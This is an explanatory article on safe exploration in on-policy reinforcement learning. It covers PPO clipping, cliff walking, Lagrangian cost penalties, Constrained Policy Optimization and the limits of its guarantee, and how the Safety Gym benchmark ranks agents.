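# Safety of on-policy reinforcement learning during training and testing

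## On-policy learning, cost limits and two kinds of safety

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An on-policy agent learns only from experience produced by its current decision rule. Some of the errors an agent makes while learning cause harm. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory robot arm that has not yet learned to assemble anything and may flail at random, hitting a person working nearby. Researchers call the problem of learning without such accidents safe exploration.

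Two broad families of methods address safety in on-policy reinforcement learning. One changes the agent's objective by adding a limit on expected harm or a penalty whose size adapts during training. The other replaces dangerous actions before the agent carries them out, as in unsupervised action planning, a 2021 method.

### A robot among hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduces a set of simulated environments, one of which will serve as a running example. A small robot drives on a flat floor, with one actuator to turn it and another to push it forward or back. Its task is to reach a goal, and each time it gets there a new goal appears somewhere else. Circles on the floor mark hazards, but the robot can drive through them, and that is often the quickest way to the goal.

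At every step, the agent observes a *state* (the robot's own motion and lidar-like readings of where the goal and hazards lie) and picks an *action* (how hard to turn and push). It receives a reward, mostly for getting closer to the goal. The simulator also reports a separate *cost*, which is 1 for each step the robot spends inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. An episode consists of many steps, and the simulator shuffles the layout before the next episode so that the agent cannot memorise a safe route.

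The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here it is a neural network. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, sometimes with later rewards discounted, and learning means changing the network so that the expected return goes up. To do this the agent needs to know which actions helped. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the standard definitions. Write V(s) for the return the policy gets on average from state s, and Q(s, a) for the return it gets if it first takes action a and then carries on as usual. The *advantage* is the difference:

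A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the robot faces a hazard with the goal just beyond it. From this state, its policy earns a reward of 10 on average, and driving straight ahead earns 12, so driving ahead has an advantage of +2. Cost advantage is calculated the same way. If the policy spends 3 further steps in hazards on average, and driving ahead raises that to 8, the action has a cost advantage of +5. An agent trained only on reward will learn to drive ahead more often.

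### Gather, update, discard

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) has become one of the most popular on-policy algorithms, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PPO, describes a simple cycle. Several copies of the agent collect a batch of data by running the current policy for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm estimates the advantage of every action in it, then makes several passes through the batch, raising the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowering that of the others. Afterwards, it discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated policy.

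The hard part is deciding how far to change the policy in one update. The batch records the states the old policy visited and what happened there. A policy that behaves very differently will visit other states, about which the batch holds little information, so the estimates are good only for policies close to the old one. A large step based on bad estimates can ruin a policy that was working, and Achiam and colleagues note that neural network policies are known for this kind of collapse.

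Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor from 2015, deals with the problem by an explicit limit. For each action in the batch it computes the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. It maximises the average of ratio times advantage, subject to a ceiling on the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The policies under that ceiling form the *trust region*. Solving this problem takes fairly heavy machinery. PPO drops the ceiling and builds the caution into the objective, which for a single action with advantage A is:

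min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and a typical ε is 0.2. Suppose the old policy chose an action 10% of the time. If the action's advantage is positive, raising its probability improves the objective only until it reaches 12%. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 8%. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when an update goes the wrong way. If an action with a negative advantage has become 50% more likely, the unclipped term is lower, so the objective keeps the full penalty. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as an approximation to TRPO's trust region that avoids its computational overhead. It is only an approximation because the clip removes the incentive to move the ratio outside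 the range but does not prevent the ratio from leaving it.

Clipping had a large effect when Schulman and colleagues tested variants of the algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks. They trained each variant on each task with three seeds (independent training runs) for a million steps per run, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The clipped version with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The version with neither a clip nor a penalty on divergence averaged −0.39, below the score of a random policy, because it scored extremely badly on one task.

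They also tried subtracting a penalty for divergence with a fixed weight, and argued that no single weight suits every problem, or even every stage of one problem. The difficulty looks mild on these tasks, where weights from 0.3 to 10 all scored between 0.62 and 0.72. The objection to fixed weights is much stronger when the penalty is for accidents.

A trust region keeps the new policy close to the old one. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with safety in the ordinary sense, because if the old policy takes the agent through hazards, policies close to it will too.

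### Cliff walking

The usual evidence that being on-policy matters for safety is a textbook grid problem called cliff walking. The start and the goal are in the two bottom corners of a grid, and the squares between them are a cliff. Every step has a reward of −1, except a step off the cliff, which has a reward of −100 and puts the agent back at the start. The agent picks the action it currently rates best nine times out of ten, and a random one otherwise.

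Q-learning and SARSA, two classic algorithms, learn different routes here. Both keep an estimate of Q for each square and move, and revise it after every step using the reward just received plus an estimate of what comes next. For the estimate of what comes next, Q-learning, which is off-policy, uses the value of the *best* next action. SARSA, which is on-policy, uses the value of the action the agent *actually takes* next, even if that action is random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Q-learning finds the shortest route, right along the edge, and the agent keeps falling off while it learns. SARSA's values take the random actions into account, so the agent settles on a path further from the edge.

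The online tutorial *Temporal Difference Learning* puts the route along the cliff edge at about 13 steps and the longer route at about 17, so walking along the edge saves 4 points. One move in ten is random and one random move in four goes down, so the chance of falling is 2.5% on each of the ten squares above the cliff. The chance of at least one fall per crossing is therefore 22%, which makes the expected loss about 22 points, compared with the 4 points saved. In the standard experiment, SARSA's total reward settles near −25 per episode and Q-learning's near −50.

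*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains that the path along the cliff edge, which Q-learning favors, is the best one if all later actions are optimal too. They aren't while the agent explores, but the agent may need exploration to find higher rewards. In the same work's simulations, more randomness meant lower reward on the cliff grid. On a second grid, with one goal worth 20 and another worth 50, some randomness helped the agent find the better goal instead of settling for the poorer one.

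PPO and TRPO share SARSA's good habit. Their V and Q describe the current policy with all its randomness, so if the robot's steering is still erratic, the estimates already include the chance of swerving into a hazard. Three things limit how much comfort to take from this:

- The protection lasts only as long as the randomness. If the agent explores less and less in the right way, SARSA converges to the same values as Q-learning, and to the same route along the edge.
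- SARSA has to fall before it can learn to keep away. Its advantage is that it falls less often afterwards.
- An on-policy learner discards its past accidents.

An on-policy agent can forget accidents because it discards each batch of data after updating its policy. Suppose a robot drives into a hazard in its fortieth batch. The update makes that manoeuvre less likely. Twenty batches later, the robot rarely goes near hazards, so its new data contain almost no examples of what happens inside them. Because all of the policy's behaviour depends on the same network weights, an update meant to improve steering elsewhere can make the old manoeuvre more likely again. Without a stored example to correct this, the robot learns of the change only by having the accident again. An off-policy learner with a memory of old experience could keep training on the first accident. The need for fresh data also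 increases the risk, since the robot must drive more to collect each batch. How often forgotten accidents recur in practice is an empirical question, and the answer surely depends on the task. On-policy learning still has the advantage of accounting for the agent's own mistakes when it evaluates the policy.

### A limit on expected cost

In cliff walking, the reward includes a penalty of −100 for falling off the cliff, a number the designer had to choose. OpenAI illustrates the difficulty of choosing such a penalty with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the fares turn out to be high enough, reckless driving is profitable. The designer can instead choose an acceptable collision rate and let the algorithm raise the fine until the car meets it.

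The formal version of this is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, and the standard reference is Altman, in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, C(π) for its expected total cost, and d for the cost limit. The problem is:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

A policy with C(π) ≤ d is *feasible*. For the robot, d might be 25 steps inside hazards per episode. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

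The definition limits only the average cost, so a policy that spends no time in hazards in half its episodes and 50 steps in the other half is feasible at d = 25. It also limits only what the cost signal counts. In the easier version of the robot's task, Ray and colleagues place a vase on the floor and attach no cost to hitting it, so a policy can smash the vase every time and still satisfy the constraint. They discuss the objection that constraints therefore only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. In reply, they conjecture that a rule such as "do not strike a human" carries over from task to task in a way that rewards do not, and that algorithms can learn costs from human data just as they learn rewards. This is plausible, but someone still has to get the cost right.

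How does an agent solve such a problem? The most common way is to turn the limit back into a penalty and adjust the penalty as training goes on. The agent maximises

R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is the price of one unit of cost. After each batch the algorithm measures the cost and updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (C(π) − d))

Here η is a small step size. If the policy's cost exceeds the limit, λ rises, and if the cost is below the limit, λ falls, though never below zero. PPO-Lagrangian trains PPO on reward minus λ times cost while this update adjusts λ. It needs very little extra code, and the designer sets a cost limit, which has a meaning outside the algorithm, instead of choosing how heavily to weigh accidents against goals.

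### One state, two actions

A small example with one state and two actions shows what the multiplier can and cannot do. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1, while action B has reward 0.4 and cost 0. The average cost may not exceed 0.25.

If the policy plays A with probability p, its expected reward is 0.4 + 0.6p and its expected cost is p. Reward rises with p, so the best feasible policy uses the highest p the limit allows, which is 0.25, and has an expected reward of 0.55.

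Now replace the limit with a fixed penalty. Action A is worth 1 − λ and action B is worth 0.4, whatever λ is.

| Multiplier λ | Value of A | Value of B | Best policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | always A | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | any mixture | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | always B | 0.4 | 0 |

Any penalty below 0.6 produces a policy with four times the permitted cost, while any penalty above 0.6 produces a safe policy that gives up 0.15 of reward unnecessarily. At exactly 0.6, the correct multiplier, every policy scores 0.4, so playing A a quarter of the time scores no better than playing it always. **No fixed penalty, even the correct one, makes the right policy the unique best one.**

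This is true of CMDPs in general. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains it using rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays all three moves with equal probability, Alice does equally well with any strategy, but Bob can exploit every strategy except the even mixture by changing his play. In a CMDP, the multiplier corresponds to Bob. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, construct a simple problem in which no weighted sum of the rewards yields the best policy.

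How much randomising matters outside toy problems depends on how coarse the choices are. The 1989 paper *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K limits on long-run average cost, an optimal policy never needs to randomise in more than K states. With a single limit, one state is enough. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, which a robot with continuous sensors does not have, but it suggests that randomising may be only a small part of the policy in a large problem. However, Szepesvári shows that in the worst case, a ban on randomising can lower performance by as much as the whole gap between the best policy and the worst.

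The more practical problem is that the right penalty depends on the rewards, which the designer usually doesn't know in these terms. If the reward of A rises from 1 to 1.2, the break-even multiplier rises from 0.6 to 0.8. A penalty of 0.7 then no longer gives a perfectly safe policy, but one that always takes the costly action. Ray and colleagues raise the same problem for full-sized tasks, where nobody can check before training whether a given penalty matches a given safety requirement. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may stop the agent from learning anything.

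An adaptive multiplier removes the need to guess λ. If λ starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1, the agent always plays A, its cost exceeds the limit by 0.75, and λ rises by 0.075 per update, reaching 0.6 after eight updates. λ keeps changing after that. In Szepesvári's simulation of a nearly identical problem, the policy swings between its two extremes unless the multiplier changes much faster than the policy.

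### Harm while learning and harm afterwards

During those eight updates the agent took the costly action every time, and the multiplier rose because of those violations. An adaptive penalty that starts at zero has to be too low before it can reach the right level, and the agent can do damage in the meantime.

This is why it helps to distinguish *training safety*, which concerns the harm an agent does while it learns, from *testing safety*, which concerns the harm the finished policy does. The two can differ greatly. The Q-learner on the cliff falls throughout training. But *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* notes that people often train Q-learning agents with random exploration and then evaluate them without it. Without exploration, the Q-learner walks along the edge in 13 steps and never falls. SARSA's agent takes 17 steps, so Q-learning has the better policy on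 a test without noise, even though it falls more often during training.

Ray and colleagues recommend measuring training safety by the *cost rate*, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps taken. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the limit is 25 per episode. If a run averages a cost of 100 per episode for the first half of training and 20 for the second half, its final policy is feasible, but its cost rate is 0.06. An agent that kept to the limit on average from the start would have a cost rate of at most 0.025. Evaluating only the final policy would miss this difference, so they report return, final cost and cost rate separately. They acknowledge that a longer run lowers the cost rate without reducing the number of accidents early in training.

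Which kind of safety matters more depends on where training takes place. Most of the successes of reinforcement learning have come in simulators, where a crash harms nobody and a developer can reasonably care only about the finished policy. On real hardware, every accident during training matters. Ray and colleagues expect training to move into the real world as agents take on tasks that are hard to simulate, especially those that involve people.

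Safety during testing is harder to establish because a policy can satisfy a constraint under some conditions and violate it under others. Szepesvári gives an example with two states, left and right, and a constraint that covers only one step. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns a reward of 1 but subtracts 1 from a safety score. Starting in the right state adds 1 to that score, and the average score must not be negative. If 60% of episodes start on the left, the agent must stay there at least a third of the time. If 80% do, it must stay at least three quarters of the time. A policy that exactly meets the constraint under the first mix of starting states therefore violates it under the second.

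## 2017: Constrained Policy Optimization

An adaptive multiplier responds to violations after they happen. Achiam and colleagues wanted to keep every policy near the cost limit, including the poor ones an agent uses before it learns a good one. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), predicts a new policy's cost before the agent runs it, then picks the most rewarding policy whose predicted cost is within the limit.

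### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

All the data come from the old policy. The direct way to check a candidate policy's cost is to run it, but the candidate might be dangerous.

CPO discounts future costs. A cost t steps ahead counts γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. With discounting, an exact formula links the costs of an old policy π and a new policy π′:

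C(π′) − C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × average of A_C(s, a), over the states π′ visits and the actions π′ takes

Here A_C is the cost advantage under the old policy, and CPO can estimate it from the batch. CPO can also adjust for the new policy's different actions, using the same probability ratio as TRPO and PPO. But the batch does not show which states the new policy would visit, so CPO averages over the old policy's states. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced TRPO, makes the same substitution for reward.

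The substitution causes little error for very small changes to the policy, because the predicted and true costs have the same slope at the old policy. For larger changes, the prediction can be inaccurate. Suppose the robot rarely enters a narrow gap between two hazards, and the new policy steers towards the gap slightly more often wherever the robot is. The old batch contains few visits to the gap, so the gap barely affects the prediction, even though the new policy might spend much of its time there.

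Achiam and colleagues bound the error in three steps:

1. In each state, average the old policy's cost advantage over the actions the new policy would take. Call the largest of these averages, ignoring sign, ε. The prediction error is at most ε/(1 − γ) times the total difference between the two policies' state frequencies.
2. That difference is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average *total variation* between the policies, which is half the summed difference in their action probabilities. If one policy turns left 50% of the time and right otherwise, and another turns left 60% of the time, their total variation is 0.1. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears again because one changed action can alter every later state.
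3. Total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, the measure that TRPO limits.

Multiplying these together gives

error ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)² × √(average KL / 2)

Kakade and Langford proved a bound of this type in 2002, but only for new policies that mix the old one with another. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* extended it to any pair of stochastic policies, using the largest divergence between the two in any state. The 2017 bound needs only the average divergence, which trust-region algorithms limit in practice.

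### The update

The obvious way to use the bound is to add the worst-case error to the predicted cost and require the sum to stay below the limit d. Achiam and colleagues show that if the first policy satisfies the constraint, updates of this kind, with a similar penalty on the reward, never exceed the limit and never lower the return.

Unfortunately, the policy then hardly changes. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the error term is about 1,400 times the square root of the KL divergence. If the predicted cost is 1 below the limit, the divergence can be at most about 0.0000005. Achiam and colleagues allowed 0.01 in their experiments, about 20,000 times as much.

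CPO therefore drops the error term and relies on a trust region to keep the error small. Each update solves this problem:

maximise the average reward advantage of the new policy

subject to C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × (average cost advantage of the new policy) ≤ d

and average KL divergence from the old policy ≤ δ

The first condition is the cost limit applied to the predicted cost. Without it, this would be TRPO.

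Even this problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so CPO simplifies it. Within a small trust region, reward and cost change almost in proportion to the change in the network's weights, so the algorithm replaces both with straight-line approximations. The KL divergence is flat at the old policy and curves upwards from there, so the algorithm approximates it with a quadratic. Write x for the change in the weights, g for the gradient of the reward objective, b for the gradient of the cost, c for the current cost minus the limit, and H for the matrix that describes the curvature of the KL divergence. The problem becomes:

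maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

Its solution has the form

x = (1/μ) H⁻¹(g − λb)

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier on cost, as before, and μ is a second multiplier that makes the step fit the trust region. With a single cost limit, both have closed-form solutions, so the algorithm can calculate them at every update without reference to their previous values. This is the main difference from PPO-Lagrangian, whose multiplier creeps up or down from wherever it was.

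For example, suppose a policy has only two weights. Raising the first by 1 adds 4 to the return and 1 to the cost, while raising the second by 1 adds 3 to the return and doesn't change the cost. The trust region allows any step of length up to 1, and the cost limit is 25.

| Current cost | Multiplier λ | Step | Predicted change in return | Predicted new cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0 | (0.8, 0.6) | +5 | 23.8 |
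| 25 | 4 | (0, 1) | +3 | 25 |
| 25.6 | 6.25 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 25 |
| 26.5 | no solution | (−1, 0) | −4 | 25.5 |

At a cost of 23, the limit doesn't affect the update, so CPO takes the same step as TRPO. At 25, it leaves the first weight unchanged and improves only the second. At 25.6, it can get back to the limit only by giving up all improvement in the return. If the cost went from 23 to 25.6 between two updates, λ would jump from 0 to 6.25 at once. The adaptive multiplier in the earlier two-action example took eight updates to rise from 0 to 0.6.

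At 26.5, no step inside the trust region brings the predicted cost down to 25. CPO then ignores reward and takes the step that lowers cost as much as the trust region allows:

x = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b

This is the *recovery step*. The agent may need several in a row to get back under the limit, and it keeps exceeding the limit until then.

H has as many rows and columns as the policy network has weights. For the four-legged robot in the experiments, the network has about 4,500 weights, so H has about 20 million entries. CPO avoids inverting H by using the conjugate gradient method, which finds an approximate answer by repeated multiplication. Because of all these approximations, the proposed step may violate the cost limit or the trust region, so CPO finishes with a *line search*, which tries the full step and shortens it until the estimates from the batch satisfy both.

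The line search catches errors from the linear and quadratic approximations, but not sampling errors, because it uses the same batch. Sampling errors can be large when accidents are rare. In one of the 2017 tasks, the limit was 0.2 accidents per episode, and a batch held about 200 full-length episodes. An agent exactly at the limit would average about 40 accidents per batch, and chance would typically move that count by about 6, or 16%.

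Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, identify three sources of error in CPO: sampling, the simplified objective and constraints, and the approximate inversion of H. They argue that these errors often make updates infeasible, and that CPO then wastes samples on recovery steps and shortened updates. The paper proposes a competing algorithm that removes the last two sources of error but not the first.

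### What the guarantee is worth

The trust region limits the average KL divergence to δ. Substituting δ into the error bound gives CPO's worst-case guarantee:

C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

The excess is relative to the limit rather than to the previous policy's cost, so violations cannot accumulate from one update to the next.

The trouble is its size. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the excess is about 1,400ε. Recall that ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any single state, from following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards. It would be zero if the policy did not change at all, because a policy's average advantage over its own actions is zero. But suppose that in the worst state the new policy's next action adds just 0.1 to expected future cost. The guarantee then permits a cost of d + 140. If the agent pays at most 1 per step, its total discounted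 cost cannot exceed 100 whatever it does. **The guarantee permits more harm than the agent could possibly cause.**

The experiments used γ = 0.995, so the guarantee allows the cost to exceed its limit by up to about 5,600ε. The highest possible cost is 200, so with a limit of 10, the guaranteed bound is below that maximum only if ε is less than about 0.034. Nobody can check whether it is, because ε is a maximum over all states, including those the agent has never visited. The trust region doesn't prevent a large ε either, because it limits the average divergence, and a policy can still change a lot in a rarely visited state.

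The bound is loose largely because of the square in its denominator. Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, point out that the corresponding bound for reward becomes meaningless as γ approaches 1, even though TRPO and similar algorithms perform best with γ close to 1. They prove a bound that replaces one factor of 1/(1 − γ) with a coefficient that depends on how the agent's movements through the environment mix over time. This shows that part of the looseness comes from the proof, not the algorithm. However, their theorem assumes a finite number of states, and an agent that doesn't know its environment's dynamics cannot calculate the coefficient.

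Even with a tighter bound, the guarantee would still assume that CPO knows the true cost and advantages and solves the original problem exactly. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) extend CPO to limit the probability of a high total cost. They acknowledge that both their bounds and CPO's leave out errors from estimating the cost and advantages. The guarantee also doesn't cover recovery steps, since it applies only when the constrained problem has a solution.

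Some descriptions of CPO are too strong. Achiam and colleagues claim "near-constraint satisfaction" in their abstract, but say in their discussion of related work that the method "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training". The theorem does not support the second claim. *CSPO* (2026) still describes the CPO step as one that "enforces feasibility at each iteration", which is true only of predicted cost, and only when no recovery step is needed.

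None of this means that CPO works badly. TRPO's bound is just as loose, and TRPO usually improves the policy anyway. It means that the case for CPO rests on experiments. (Even a perfect guarantee of this form would cover only average cost. Later trust-region methods aim for zero cost.)

### Circle and Gather

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running quickly around a large circle but has to stay inside a strip much narrower than the circle. The strip has no walls, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside it. In Gather, the agent earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

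They used three kinds of agent: a point that moves in the plane, a four-legged "ant" with 8 actuators, and a simple humanoid with 10. They tried every combination of agent and task except the humanoid in Gather. They ran 5 seeds for each point task and 10 for each of the others.

| Task | Cost limit | Longest episode, in steps | Steps per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 65 | 50,000 |
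| Ant-Circle | 10 | 500 | 100,000 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 15 | 50,000 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 100,000 |

"Constrained Policy Optimization" mainly compared CPO with primal-dual optimization (PDO), which uses an adaptive multiplier. To make the comparison fair, PDO was given the same trust-region steps and line search as CPO, so the two differed only in how they set the multiplier. The paper also tested ordinary TRPO, which ignores cost, to check that the tasks involve a real conflict between reward and safety. TRPO's policies exceeded the cost limit, confirming the conflict.

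### Cost shaping

In four of the five tasks, the cost that CPO limited was not the true cost. Achiam and colleagues knew that their approximations would let some violations through, so they built in a safety margin. They limited

C⁺ = C + Δ

where Δ is the estimated probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps. A small neural network, the *failure predictor*, makes this estimate, and the algorithm retrains it at every update on the agent's recent experience. It looks 5 steps ahead in Point-Circle and 20 steps ahead in the ant and humanoid tasks. They did not use it in Point-Gather, where episodes last only 15 steps.

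Since Δ is never negative, a policy that keeps C⁺ within the limit keeps C within it too. Shaping also gives the algorithm more to learn from. In Circle, the true cost is 0 inside the strip and 1 outside it, so a step that ends just inside the edge has the same cost as one that ends in the middle. With shaping, the cost starts to rise before the agent reaches the edge. The failure predictor has to learn what leads to an unsafe state, so it is least reliable early in training, when the agent has seen few examples.

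For every task except Point-Gather, the main plots show C⁺ instead of the true cost. When a curve sits exactly on the limit, the true cost is below it, but the plot doesn't show by how much. This gap is good for safety, but the agent may be giving up reward that a limit on the true cost would have allowed.

A separate experiment does show the true cost for the two ant tasks. Without shaping, CPO nearly satisfied the limit. With shaping, the remaining violations almost disappeared. The good safety results in the ant tasks therefore come from both CPO and the failure predictor, although CPO seems to account for most of the effect.

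### Results against fixed and adaptive penalties

Achiam and colleagues' clearest result comes from training agents with TRPO on reward minus a fixed penalty, which was the shaped cost multiplied by 1, 5 or 50. In Ant-Circle, agents trained with a multiplier of 1 collected reward but ran up massive costs, while those trained with a multiplier of 5 avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward.

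The earlier example with two actions had the same kind of jump, between penalties of 0.5 and 0.7. That jump came from the arithmetic of a toy problem, but Ant-Circle shows that it can also happen in a more realistic task. A designer could search for a better penalty between 1 and 5, but each attempt requires another full training run with its own accidents.

CPO stayed close to the limit in all five tasks. In Point-Circle and Point-Gather it followed the limit almost exactly. PDO usually ended with a feasible policy but went over or under the limit during training, and its returns were no better than CPO's.

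Ant-Circle shows that PDO struggled because its multiplier rose too slowly. For about 350 updates the ant could barely run, so it seldom left the strip and there was little excess cost to raise PDO's multiplier. Then the ant learned to run and the cost rose sharply. The multiplier rose by 0.01 for each unit of excess cost, so an excess of 10 added only 0.1 per update. If the right penalty for a running ant is somewhere between 1 and 5, as the fixed-penalty results suggest, PDO would need at least ten updates at that level of excess to reach it, while CPO can make the change in one.

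Achiam and colleagues tried to fix this in the point tasks by starting PDO with a high multiplier of 1,000. This kept the agents within the limit but could substantially reduce their return. They also argue that it wouldn't help in a case like Ant-Circle, where the multiplier could fall while the agent stays within the limit early in training, and again be too low when the agent learns something new.

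This proves little about adaptive penalties in general, for three reasons. First, PDO's performance depends on how quickly its multiplier changes, and Achiam and colleagues tried only two learning rates for it, 0.001 and 0.01. The higher rate did better, so an even higher one might have improved performance further.

Second, CPO also needed tuning. Its advantage estimates combine costs the agent observed with predictions from a value network, and one setting controls how quickly the estimator discounts the observed costs. Without this discounting in the ant and humanoid tasks, CPO greatly overestimated how much changes in the policy would affect cost, so it took unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues found a good value by trying three, a search that would have caused accidents on real hardware.

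Third, the paper compares the methods by eye, giving learning curves but no total for the cost each method incurred during training. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) describes the 2017 comparisons as qualitative and recommends using the cost rate instead. The thesis reprints the 2017 results and adds that they suggest an edge for CPO, but that "the story is complicated and merits further analysis". By then he had reason to be cautious, because CPO had done poorly against adaptive penalties on the Safety Gym benchmark in 2019.

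## 2019: Safety Gym reverses the ranking

CPO did poorly on Safety Gym, a benchmark that Ray and colleagues released in November 2019 because researchers were testing safe exploration methods on different tasks and judging them in different ways. Achiam, who invented CPO, was one of the benchmark's two lead authors. OpenAI called the first results preliminary, but also described them as "overturning a previous result in the field", namely the 2017 comparison between CPO and adaptive penalties.

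### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym has three robots. Point is the small robot from the running example. Car has two wheels with separate motors, which it has to coordinate even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each and must learn to walk before it can do anything useful.

Each robot can face three tasks, and each task has two levels of difficulty with unsafe objects.

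| Task | What earns reward | What incurs cost at level 1 | What changes at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching a series of goal positions | Entering hazards | More hazards, and vases that now carry a cost |
| Button | Pressing whichever button is lit | Entering hazards, touching gremlins, pressing a wrong button | More hazards and gremlins |
| Push | Pushing a box to a series of goal positions | Entering hazards | More hazards, and pillars that now carry a cost |

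The objects require different kinds of caution. The robot can pass through a hazard, but a pillar blocks its way and a vase slides when touched. Gremlins move, so the robot has to stay out of their path. The button that earns reward now may incur a cost a moment later, so an agent can't simply learn to seek or avoid buttons.

Safety Gym combines three robots, three tasks and two difficulty levels into 18 constrained environments. Another nine contain no unsafe objects, so researchers can use them to check whether an agent can do the task at all. In the Goal task, level 2 has more than twice as many hazards and vases as level 1. Level 1 has 8 hazards and 1 vase, while level 2 has 10 of each, according to *Goal*, a documentation page for the benchmark's successor, Safety-Gymnasium.

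Although the layouts are random, Ray and colleagues did not set any aside for testing, so the final scores measure performance in new arrangements of familiar objects, not in unfamiliar conditions. Achiam acknowledges a larger limitation in his thesis, where he calls the hazards crude representations of those in robotics. He considers the benchmark useful for judging a learning procedure, but not for judging whether a real system is safe to deploy.

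### The case for a separate cost

Safety Gym reports cost separately from reward. Ray and colleagues defend this choice partly by arguing that the right fixed penalty is hard to guess. They add that even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does not ensure safety during training.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also draws on engineering practice to argue for constraints. Safety engineers identify the conditions that lead to harm and require the system to stay away from them. Such requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the measured cost makes the system no safer in any useful sense. A cost limit expresses this directly, whereas a penalty still reduces the agent's reward for every unit of cost.

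Ray and colleagues reject two other definitions of safety. Some researchers define safety as low variance in the return, or a good return in the worst cases, but this still mixes safety with success at the task. Others call an agent safe if it can undo everything it does, which is sensible for some robots but also forbids good actions that are irreversible.

The main objection to constraints, described in the first section, is that somebody still has to specify the cost correctly. Ray and colleagues reply that prohibitions transfer between tasks. They also conjecture that dividing instructions into "do"s and "don't"s narrows the set of behaviours a learning algorithm has to search, and so reduces the data it needs. To test part of this reply, they propose training an agent on one task, switching it to another with the same safety rules, and checking whether it still obeys them. They leave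 that experiment to future work, so the 2019 results support constraints as a workable way to train agents but provide little evidence about whether safety rules carry over.

### Three measures and a ranking rule

Safety Gym compares agents on return, final cost and cost rate. An agent whose final cost is over the limit ranks below every agent within it, whatever their returns. When two agents within the limit have trained for equally long, one *dominates* the other if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate, and is no worse on the other measure. If one has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate, the rule doesn't rank them.

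This rule is so strict that an agent that never moves or touches anything ranks above one that completes every task at a cost of 26 when the limit is 25. It suits cases where the limit must not be exceeded, but it makes the ranking depend heavily on the exact limit.

Ray and colleagues call the choice of cost rate "potentially controversial". They count all cost, rather than only the cost above the limit, because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. This is reasonable for accidents but fits poorly with their argument about saturation. If cost below the limit does no meaningful harm, an agent should get no credit for reducing it further, but the ranking rule gives credit for that reduction.

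They also admit that cost rate doesn't show instability between episodes. An agent with a cost of 25 in every episode and one that alternates between 0 and 50 both have a cost rate of 0.025 over 1,000-step episodes, but the second is clearly less desirable.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, extend this criticism to what happens within an episode. Ten separate one-step visits to a forbidden region add up to the same cost as one ten-step stay, though the long stay may be much more dangerous. Their measure takes the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, divides it by the episode's length, and keeps the worst value in each batch. They then average the highest of these values over each third of training.

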